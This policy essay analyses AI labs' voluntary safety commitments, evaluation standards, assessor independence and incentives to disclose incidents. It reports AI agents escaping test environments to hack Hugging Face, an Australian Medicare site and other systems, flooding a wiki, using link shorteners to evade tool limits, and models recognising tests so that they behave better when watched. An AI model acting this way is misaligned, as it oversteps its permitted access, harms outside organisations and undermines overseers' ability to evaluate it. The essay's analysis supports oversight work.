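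In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". As Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, the signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body.

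Google has a reasonable defence on timing. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments say how soon a report must follow a release, so publishing one three weeks after the release does not clearly break either set. Yet a safety report is much less useful once millions of people are using the model, and a company that can call any release experimental can postpone its report indefinitely.

The complaint about outside testing is stronger. In Seoul, Google promised to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing its models. In April it did not answer when reporters asked whether the British or American government had tested this model. It told TIME only in August that it had shared the model with the UK institute and with private testers such as Apollo Research, and that the institute had received it after the release. The Seoul text does not require governments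 to test models before release, so the late access was not a breach. But it meant the UK institute could not warn Google about a danger before the public got the model.

Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after releasing it. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model" because its other models were more capable. The commitments covered only the most advanced models and let companies decide which ones those were. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by late August.

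Google's delay drew critical press coverage and a letter from members of parliament, but the government took no action. Peter Kyle, the technology minister, had said before the 2024 election that he would require leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.

### How companies rewrote their frameworks

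Companies write their own safety frameworks and can change them at any time. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the final version, published in August, it said only that it "may" give outside teams or government agencies fuller versions of its publications. xAI also said in the draft that it would notify law enforcement immediately in some situations, but changed this to "may" in the final version.

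Stelling and colleagues add that the draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, which xAI removed from the final version. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI did not explain the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether it decided the thresholds were badly designed or wanted to avoid the problem of Grok 4 exceeding them.

Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally when it rewrote its framework in February 2026. Unlike xAI, it published a long explanation. This follows the procedure agreed in Seoul, which lets companies change their approach if they give reasons. Removing the commitment is harder to reconcile with the agreement's substance, because the promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks had no exception for companies acting alone.

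The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and that some companies now made a pause depend on what their competitors did. Supporters of such conditions can argue that if one careful company stops, less careful ones will take its place. But if every company waits for the others, none will pause. A code that bound all the leading developers could address this free-rider problem better than separate frameworks can.

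Some revisions made frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and risks from using models inside the company. Meta added provisions on losing control of a model. These changes require companies to look for more dangers, whereas the pause commitments would have limited what they could do after finding one. A framework can therefore become longer and more detailed while limiting the company less.

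### Did the promises decay or lead to laws?

Critics see this record as evidence that promises weaken over time when there is no penalty for breaking them. When the Biden administration announced the commitments, it said it would take "decisive action" to keep Americans safe. By February 2025 the new vice president, JD Vance, was arguing that policies for growth should come before safety. The timing supports the critics, because most of the lapses and revisions came after that change, as the bargaining models would predict when firms stop expecting a law.

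But competition between developers also increased over the same period and could have had the same effect. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under more pressure than before to be first. Some promises also did not weaken over time, because companies such as Mistral had not carried them out in the first place.

Supporters can reply that the commitments spread practices that legislators later adopted. METR's first comparison of safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers 12, nine of which set thresholds for dangerous abilities. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the EU's code calls for measurable levels of risk. Companies that had already set thresholds would have struggled to argue to legislators that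 setting them was impossible.

The Seoul commitments probably helped spread safety frameworks, but the idea came earlier. METR proposed it in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September, eight months before the summit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published theirs before it. Companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Naver published theirs only afterwards, so the shared deadline is a more plausible explanation for those frameworks.

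Outside testing has followed a similar path but has not gone as far. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to government testing, and in September 2026 OpenAI backed a House bill that would require leading developers to bring in outside evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, cautioned in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that such evaluators "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She wants companies to be required to fix the faults that evaluators find.

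Each reading fits part of the evidence because the two concern different promises. Practices that cost little or help sell a product, such as describing a model's abilities, became normal, and legislators could then make some of them compulsory. Keeping the promise to stop development could put a company behind its competitors, and four leading developers weakened that promise.

Laws may also explain some of the progress that supporters attribute to voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and Europe approached. But a law that makes a company follow its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. California's law sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for these companies and may do little to stop them from breaking promises that are expensive to keep.

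The early commitments do not seem to have stopped California or the EU from passing laws. Britain delayed legislation, reportedly because of the Trump administration's position rather than confidence in the companies' promises. The commitments' effect on the US Congress, which has not passed a similar law, is harder to judge. The White House commitments were supposed to last only until regulation replaced them, but they included no deadline for that.

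## What must a standard for AI evaluation specify?

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro dragged on because Google's promises did not define when a model counts as released or how soon a safety report must follow. A standard is checkable if two competent outsiders with the same evidence would agree on whether a company had met it. "We test our models thoroughly before release" is only a statement of intent, since outsiders could disagree about whether a week of testing is thorough. "We give an outside tester the final version for 20 working days before any customer can use it" is checkable because anyone with the dates can verify it.

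A checkable rule can still be too lax, but if it specifies 20 days, critics can argue that this is too short and propose 40. With a vague rule, a company can always claim to have complied.

### Eight things to settle

A standard must first specify which models it covers. A threshold based on training computation misses some capable models, so a standard could use one based on ability instead. Companies would then have to run a quick screening test on every model to find out which ones need the full set of tests. Covering every model that scores close to the company's best would also stop a developer from skipping a model's safety report because it has a more capable one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

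The standard must also specify when developers test their models. Many promises apply only before release, but a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The standard must therefore apply before a company first uses a model internally, and it must cover how to isolate the tests themselves. Companies update models often, and a full retest after every small change would be impractical, so the standard could require one after specific changes, such as giving a model control of a web browser.

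Testers' access affects what they can find. A tester who can use only the public version of a model may learn that its safeguards block dangerous questions, but not what the model could do without them. The number of attempts also affects the result. Suppose a model produces a working cyberattack in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries ten times has an 18% chance of seeing one, and a tester who tries a hundred times has an 87% chance. Unless the standard sets a minimum number of attempts, cheaper tests with fewer attempts will make the model look safer.

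A standard must also specify how to test for each risk it names. A company could test for "biosecurity" by asking a model exam questions about viruses, or by measuring whether it helps a beginner complete difficult laboratory work. The second test is much closer to the real danger but costs far more.

Companies should decide before testing which results will make them delay a launch or add safeguards, because afterwards they will be tempted to explain a bad result away. The pass mark also has to allow for chance. A model that misbehaves in 1% of uses has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If people use that model a million times a day, it will misbehave about 10,000 times daily.

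The other three items are who may act as assessor and who pays them, what the company publishes, and what happens after a failure. Companies can publish the methods, scope and overall result without giving attackers usable instructions, and send the sensitive details only to officials. The standard should specify who must be told about a failure and within how many days, and who decides when the company can start using the model again.

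### The accord, SAFA and the EU code compared

The table compares the White House accord, the plan for SAFA and the safety chapter of the EU's AI code. "Vague" means the text or plan covers a matter but leaves the important choice open. SAFA is still a plan, so "absent" in its column means its founders have not publicly settled the matter.

| Item | White House accord | SAFA plan | EU code, safety chapter |
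|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Vague: "frontier models", with no definition | Vague: frontier models | Specified: models with "systemic risk" under the AI Act |
| When to test | Vague: monitoring in training and deployment, with no test dates | Absent | Specified before release; vague for internal use, where companies choose the checkpoints |
| Testers' access | Absent | Absent | Vague: "adequate" access and time, with 20 working days as a guide |
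| Risks and tests | Risks specified; tests absent | Absent | Four risks specified; tests vague |
| Result that triggers action | Absent | Absent | Vague: companies set their own limits and must not proceed beyond them |
| Assessor and payment | Vague: "independent", with no definition | Absent: the founders disagree on whether SAFA should test | Vague: qualified and independent, with exceptions |
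| Publication | Absent | Absent | Reports to officials specified; public summaries vague |
| After a failure | Vague: directors ensure that the company fixes problems | Absent | Specified: first reports on serious incidents due in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The EU code is the most complete, but it too lets companies decide which evaluation result triggers action, so two developers could set different limits for the same danger. They must give their limits to the AI Office, which can challenge weak ones and later ask whether a company kept to them. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes rules that a public agency can hold it to.

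A one-page accord could hardly settle all eight items, and its signatories promised to develop standards together later. The December meeting with the government's AI task force added dates but few definitions. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the companies must announce controls for "critical areas" that nobody has defined, and have no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards. Their roadmaps, due by 31 December, could fill in several rows of the table if they include test dates and limits.

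In October, the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A checkable version of this instruction would define an incident and set a deadline for reporting it. Without a definition, a company could decide not to report a model that briefly left its test environment and did no damage.

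### Auditing controls and testing models

The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator" to do the outside assessment, although the two do different jobs. Suppose a company has a rule that no model may launch until the head of security has signed the test results. An auditor would check ten recent launches for the signature and ask whether the head of security had ever refused to sign. An evaluator would try to make the model write a working attack.

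A company can pass an assessment of its procedures but fail an assessment of its model, or the reverse. If the security tests are too easy, the company may have every required signature and still have a dangerous model. An evaluator may also find nothing wrong with the current model at a company whose managers routinely skip tests when they are in a hurry, but that result is weak evidence that the next model will be safe.

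Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Executives had asked for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without appropriate security checks. An auditor with access to those emails could have found the problem, which an evaluator who received only the model could not have detected.

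Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that good assessments need both kinds of expertise and that neither automatically qualifies someone to judge a whole AI system. Some firms have started to combine them. The accountants' professional body, AICPA, and the certification company AIUC now jointly offer an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. A company can still follow the accord by choosing only the cheaper of the two assessments.

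### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Desai mainly objects that the accord requires independent assessments without defining who may do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow set of questions and receive a favourable report. Customers might then take the report as an assessment of the whole model. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties to the developer, and an independent check on the quality of their work.

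Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain customers if the accord required them. But good evidence from other industries supports the concern about conflicts of interest.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported that dirty factories met the legal limit. The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept choosing and paying its own auditors. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited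 cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund or repeated measurements. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging an AI model. But if auditors will misreport a number that an inspector can check the next day, they may find it even easier to soften a judgement about a model's safety, because a judgement is harder to disprove.

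US law still lets companies pay their own financial auditors, but it limits the pressure this puts on the auditors. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act made a committee of independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. It also stopped audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect the firms' work. The accord already has the board committee, so the signatories could let that committee choose the assessor and ban the assessor from selling them other services.

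*Accreditation*, in which a separate body confirms that an assessor is competent and impartial, would help exclude unqualified firms, but it does not make the assessor's task more demanding. The firms that certified chemical companies under Responsible Care were accredited, and researchers found no clear effect of certification on pollution or accidents.

Accreditation could also make the shortage of assessors worse at first. Few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks, and many of the people with the right skills work for the developers. The EU code makes an exception for this shortage, allowing a company to go without outside evaluators if it has searched early and found nobody qualified. The exception is reasonable, but it gives companies little reason to help new assessors get started.

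There are few evaluators and few clients, so each group depends heavily on the other. If an evaluator earns equal fees from all six signatories and one drops it after a harsh report, it loses a sixth of its income. But because evaluators are scarce, they can insist on better terms, including the right to publish. If many more evaluators enter the market, competition for clients may make them more lenient, as it has in other industries. Assigning evaluators from a central pool would remove the incentive to be lenient, however many evaluators there were.

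A central pool would be harder to run for AI than for factories. Developers would have to let in assessors they had not chosen, some of whom might soon work for a competitor. The pool's managers would need rules on secrecy and on how long assessors must wait before taking a job with a rival. They would also have to avoid depending on the developers, which is a reason to consider a government tester.

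### CAISSI as a public tester

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, does not need fees from the companies it assesses. It evaluates models that developers choose to share. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US government access to new models before release (CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, 2026). The immediate cause was Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company declined to release it publicly. Chris Fall, who then led the centre, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI.

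CAISSI does not depend on companies for money, but it relies on them to provide models to test. It has no power to block a release, and a developer that dislikes the results can stop sharing its models.

Its independence from politicians is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there.

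The investigation also found that CAISSI had no permanent leader. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and less than the $15 million that Third Way had considered too small. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

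Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry, which the president has largely trusted to police itself. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. Outsiders could most easily judge the critics' fear by reading the centre's reports. A well-funded tester that publishes nothing might help officials, but it cannot reassure the public or show whether a company's own tests were honest.

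The investigation contrasts this with car safety, where US government researchers crash cars with dummies inside, publish the results and set national standards. They can buy the same cars as any customer, whereas CAISSI needs a developer's permission to test a model before release. A standard could reduce this dependence on permission by making access a condition of membership, so that a company that withdrew access after a bad result would have to leave the whole arrangement.

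### Models that recognise tests

Even an independent assessor with full access may get misleading results, because AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Evaluators often invent a situation, such as an office where the model finds a secret it could misuse. If the story is too neat or the emails look artificial, a model trained on a lot of text about AI testing can recognize the test and behave better than it would in real use.

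Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no extreme misbehaviour, according to Anthropic's February 2026 report on the model. But the model wrote so often that it was probably being tested, Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments. An accurate public summary would have been that the evaluator could not tell how the model tends to behave. Few standards allow for that result, because they require a model to pass or fail.

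Carmakers caused a similar problem on purpose. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Researchers had found higher emissions when they measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model can deceive its testers in this way without an engineer programming it to, because it can learn to recognise tests as a side effect of becoming more capable.

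Testers have several partial remedies when models can recognise tests. They can build scenarios from records of real work, so that they contain fewer clues that they are tests. They can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers can also try to suppress the internal activity associated with this recognition and check whether the model behaves worse.

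A standard could require testers to report how often the model seemed to recognise the test, as pollsters report a margin of error. It could also require companies to monitor models in real use and compare what they find with the test results. If a model never misuses a password in a thousand tests but does so several times in its first month of real use, the tests have overstated its safety. Monitoring cannot prevent the first failures, so it cannot fully replace testing before release.

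A model's ability to recognise a test matters less when the test measures ability rather than behaviour. A model that solves a hard hacking task has shown that it can, even if it recognised the test. A low score is less informative, since the model may have held back or the tester may not have tried hard enough.

### Tests that wear out

Tests of ability, by contrast, soon become too easy for models. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the limit of all the company's existing cybersecurity tests. Once every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, the test can no longer show which model is more dangerous. A test also loses value if its questions leak onto the internet, because developers may then accidentally train a model on the answers.

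METR had the same difficulty with a measure called the *time horizon*. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to finish software tasks, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. Their first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, but the plausible range ran from 6 to 98 hours because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. If a standard had required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, nobody could have said whether Opus 4.6 needed them.

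Replacing outdated tests becomes more expensive as models improve. Suppose a new task takes a skilled person 100 hours, and testers pay three people $100 an hour to attempt it so they can compare the model with humans. One task costs $30,000, and a set of 50 costs $1.5 million, or 15% of CAISSI's annual budget. Models may solve the whole set within a few months.

### What to fix and what to leave open

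A standard that lists particular tests could be out of date before a legislature finishes debating it. Besides wasting money, an outdated list could let companies keep passing a test that no longer detects the danger and truthfully announce that they meet the standard. If the old test has become so easy that every model exceeds its danger threshold, companies would have to treat harmless models like dangerous ones, and would probably press officials to ignore the rule.

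The best argument for leaving the choice of tests to a private body such as SAFA is that it could replace a test in weeks. A US agency often needs more than a year to change a formal rule, and European standards can take longer. A private body could also keep a secret set of questions for testing all its members' models, and notice when a test has become too easy for several companies' models.

The same speed would let members weaken the tests. If an important model failed a test just before its launch, they might claim that the test was outdated. A public authority could require the body to run the old and new tests on the same models and publish the comparison, so that outsiders could see whether the new test was easier. The authority could also have perhaps 30 days to reject a change.

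Most of the eight items do not need to change so quickly. The authority could fix the rules on timing, access, independence, publication and reporting for several years, because they do not depend on what the latest models can do. It could also use harm to define the level of danger that requires action, such as giving a beginner substantial help with making a biological weapon, and let the private body decide how to measure it.

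The authority would also need a rule for when no good test exists. If companies may release any model that tests have not shown to be dangerous, they benefit from tests that no longer detect danger. The rule could instead require them to treat a model as dangerous until they can show otherwise. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make dangerous weapons. Such a rule would sometimes require unnecessary safeguards for harmless models, but it would also give developers a reason to pay for better tests.

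## Why does no firm want to be the first to disclose?

Even a well-designed standard depends on companies reporting what they find in their tests and records. A company is often the first, and sometimes the only one, to learn that its model has broken into someone else's computers. Several companies might each be willing to report such incidents if the others did too, but none wants to go first.

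### Why silence should unravel

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why firms might voluntarily publish bad news. Suppose five AI companies had zero, one, two, three and four serious incidents last year, and each can prove its number at no cost. If nobody publishes, customers assume that every company had two, the average. The companies with zero and one therefore gain by publishing.

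Customers can then work out that the three silent companies averaged three incidents, so the company with two publishes as well. That raises the average for the remaining pair to 3.5, and the company with three publishes. Only the worst company stays silent, and everyone can guess its number anyway. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

Unravelling requires that publishing does a company no harm, that outsiders can verify what it publishes, and that they know it has the information. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed what happens when the first condition fails. Suppose publishing hurts a company as much as 1.2 extra incidents would, because competitors and lawyers can use the details. The companies with zero and one incidents still publish. Publishing would leave the company with two incidents as badly off as if it had 3.2, but customers will assume it had three if it stays silent. The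 three worst companies therefore publish nothing, and customers cannot tell them apart.

Ronald Dye described another obstacle in 1985. Outsiders may not know whether a silent firm has anything to report. Suppose 50 out of 100 companies have searched their records. Of those 50, 20 found a serious incident and kept quiet, while 30 found nothing and announced it. A customer should put the chance that a silent company is hiding an incident at only 29%, because 50 of the 70 silent companies never searched.

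A company that honestly reports finding no incidents may still be wrong. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered those tests while preparing records for METR, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. If a company can overlook its own incidents, outsiders have good reason to doubt a clean result from a less thorough search.

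### A worked example with five firms

Suppose each of five companies has had one incident. A company that discloses its incident gains 3 units of trust from customers and officials. Disclosure also attracts journalists, lawyers and investigators, whose scrutiny does 10 units of harm in total, split equally among the companies that disclose. A company that stays silent gains and loses nothing unless someone exposes it, which has a 0.2 chance of happening.

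| Companies disclosing | Scrutiny for each | Net gain for each | Penalty for concealment needed to make disclosure worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −7 | More than 35 |
| 2 | 5 | −2 | More than 10 |
| 3 | 3.3 | −0.3 | More than 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.5 | +0.5 | None |
| 5 | 2 | +1 | None |

A company that discloses alone loses 7 for certain. If it stays silent, it has a one-in-five chance of being exposed, so disclosure is better only if its total loss from exposure would exceed 35. If that total includes the full 10 from scrutiny, the extra punishment for hiding the incident has to exceed 25.

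All five companies prefer disclosing together to staying silent together, but none gains unless at least four disclose, so each needs to be confident that most of the others will too. Once three have disclosed, another company does better by joining them, even if nobody would punish its silence. Pollution codes differ because a firm may gain by leaving while everyone else complies.

The example's most doubtful assumption is that scrutiny is split equally among the companies that disclose. Investigators may examine each company separately, or concentrate on the one with the worst incident. If each company that disclosed lost 10 to scrutiny, however many others came forward, its net loss would always be 7 and it would gain nothing by waiting for others to join it. Whether collective disclosure can work therefore depends partly on how investigators behave.

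### What OpenAI disclosed, and what others found

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's servers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports, citing a later court complaint, that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August.

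OpenAI could hardly have kept this incident secret for long, because Hugging Face investigated the intrusion itself and found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The case is therefore weak evidence that companies will disclose incidents they could hide.

OpenAI did not disclose another episode until outsiders found it. Its agents had been writing to DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts there. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company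 said it was "past time for us to define standards".

The rules followed on 16 September. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions, and came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new process for reporting problems inside the company. The timing suggests that exposure pushed OpenAI to act. But a company under investigation also has less to lose from further disclosures, because it already faces much of the scrutiny they would bring.

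### The email to Australia

OpenAI's agents had also entered an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent assigned to research medical spending failed to get the data it was looking for from one agency and broke into the Medicare site instead. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs.

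On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency responsible about a "security vulnerability", using an inbox for public tip-offs. OpenAI explained in the email that one of its models had found and used the flaw, and offered a briefing. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear about the incident until nine days after OpenAI had sent the email.

About 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI recorded the incident. Reluctance to disclose can explain at most the other 29, and the company may have needed some of those to check what had happened. Even so, a month is a long time to leave another organisation unaware of a flaw in its website.

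Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had given notice in an unacceptable way, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). An inquiry would consider criminal charges against the company and examine why Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive".

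OpenAI's experience could discourage other companies from reporting similar incidents. Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI disclosed it, and the company then faced possible prosecution and the anger of Prime Minister Albanese. Information Age adds that the incident strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI might have faced no consequences if it had stayed silent. But Albanese objected to the delay as well as the breach, so an earlier warning might have met a milder response.

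### Anthropic goes second

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own test records. It found three incidents within a day, notified those affected on 27 July and published an account on 30 July. In all three cases, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left Claude connected to the internet although its instructions said it was not. Claude mistook real computer systems for parts of a simulated hacking exercise.

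The most serious of the three incidents involved a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a Claude model uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems then downloaded and ran. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic could therefore probably have hidden these incidents, so its disclosure is better evidence of voluntary openness than OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident.

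The sequence fits the worked example, in which a company loses less by disclosing after another has done so. Anthropic could also compare itself with OpenAI, which had no earlier case to use for comparison. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then pointed out that OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape, whereas Claude had used a connection that people had left open by mistake.

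However, Anthropic may not have known about the incidents before July. If so, OpenAI's disclosure mattered because a competitor learned from it what to look for. Anthropic urged other developers to do similar reviews, and the public benefited from a search that might not have happened if OpenAI had stayed silent. OpenAI received nothing in return, which is one reason firms disclose less than would be good for everyone.

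Anthropic still faced some scrutiny despite going second. The European Commission questioned both companies in October. The same month, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on milder incidents, some of them involving the websites of federal, state and local agencies. According to the report, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool.

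Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but it did not name the organisations. It said they had asked not to be named, and that more detail could expose weaknesses in their systems. Both reasons are sensible, since a published flaw helps attackers until someone fixes it. But without the names and details, outsiders cannot check Anthropic's judgement that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact".

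### Punishment for the incident or for telling

The complaints in the lawsuits and inquiries that followed OpenAI's disclosures concern the incidents, or what OpenAI held back about them. Their timing, though, could suggest that officials punish openness.

| Action | Complaint about the incident | Complaint about silence or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest group's lawsuit, 29 September | OpenAI failed to rein in agents it knew were out of control | Not its main subject |
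| Australian inquiry, September | The breach may have been a crime | Notice came late and went to a general inbox |
| Coalition of 15 US states | The July model lacked adequate safeguards | States demanded more transparency |
| California's lawsuit, 16 November | OpenAI tested dangerous models without enough protection | It misled the public and withheld details from investigators |

The group's suit seeks to hold OpenAI liable for the attack itself (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Its central claim is that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit also seeks a court order to stop the agents hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The states' demand appears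 in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

California sent OpenAI a subpoena on 30 September and sued in November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public". According to the state's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

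Lawyers at other companies could draw opposite conclusions from the lawsuit. OpenAI gave the state the figure of 80, and the state then used it in court, so a cautious lawyer might advise saying less. But according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and self-serving blog posts, so a different lawyer could reasonably advise telling investigators everything at once. A court has yet to judge these allegations.

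OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. A company that disclosed early and received most of the scrutiny would be expected to make this complaint, although California can answer that the attack on Hugging Face was unusually serious.

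Punishing an incident can unintentionally discourage disclosure. Suppose a court would fine any of the five companies 5 for its incident, however the facts came out. A company that discloses alone would then lose 12 for certain, while a silent one would have only a one-in-five chance of being fined. The penalty for concealment would have to exceed 55, instead of 35, to make disclosure worthwhile. Each unit added to the fine raises that threshold by four.

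California's financial penalties are small by this standard. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted one violation by each defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money and change how it tests models, which could cost the company far more.

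### Quieter ways to avoid notice

A company that doesn't look for problems never has to choose between disclosing them and staying silent. In Dye's model, outsiders treat a company that never searched its records much like one that searched and hid the result. A rule that covers only the incidents a company "knows about" gives companies another reason not to look, because it puts a legal burden on those that do. Officials could instead require every company to keep its test records, search them regularly and publish how many it searched.

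Refusing to sign a code also reduces a company's exposure to criticism. If it never promises to report incidents, journalists cannot fault it for breaking that promise. Some companies refuse for better reasons, such as believing that the terms are badly written. Outsiders can partly tell which companies these are by checking whether they publish comparable information in another form.

Developers can also avoid duties that apply only above a threshold. They can train a model with slightly less computation than the threshold, describe a new model as a minor version of an old one, or say that it is not a frontier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

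Thresholds for reporting incidents leave room for judgement too. If a code requires reports only of "serious" incidents, someone has to decide whether unauthorised access to a government server's internal files is serious if the files contain no personal data. The company should not make that decision alone, because it knows how much a report would hurt it. It could send officials a short notice of every unauthorised entry into an outside system and let them decide which entries need a full report.

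### Reporting on the same day

The simplest remedy in the worked example is for all five companies to report on the same day. Each would send its incidents to a neutral body, which would publish the reports together only if at least four companies took part, so no company would risk a loss of 7. Companies with nothing to report would also have to file, stating what they had searched, so that a missing report would look suspicious.

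Joint reporting works less well when incidents differ in severity. If one company's incident was so bad that it attracted half the scrutiny, that company would lose 2 by taking part even if everyone else did, and its incident is the one the public most needs to hear about. A shared date would also be dangerously slow for victims. Companies should warn an organisation they have broken into immediately, and save only the public account for the joint release.

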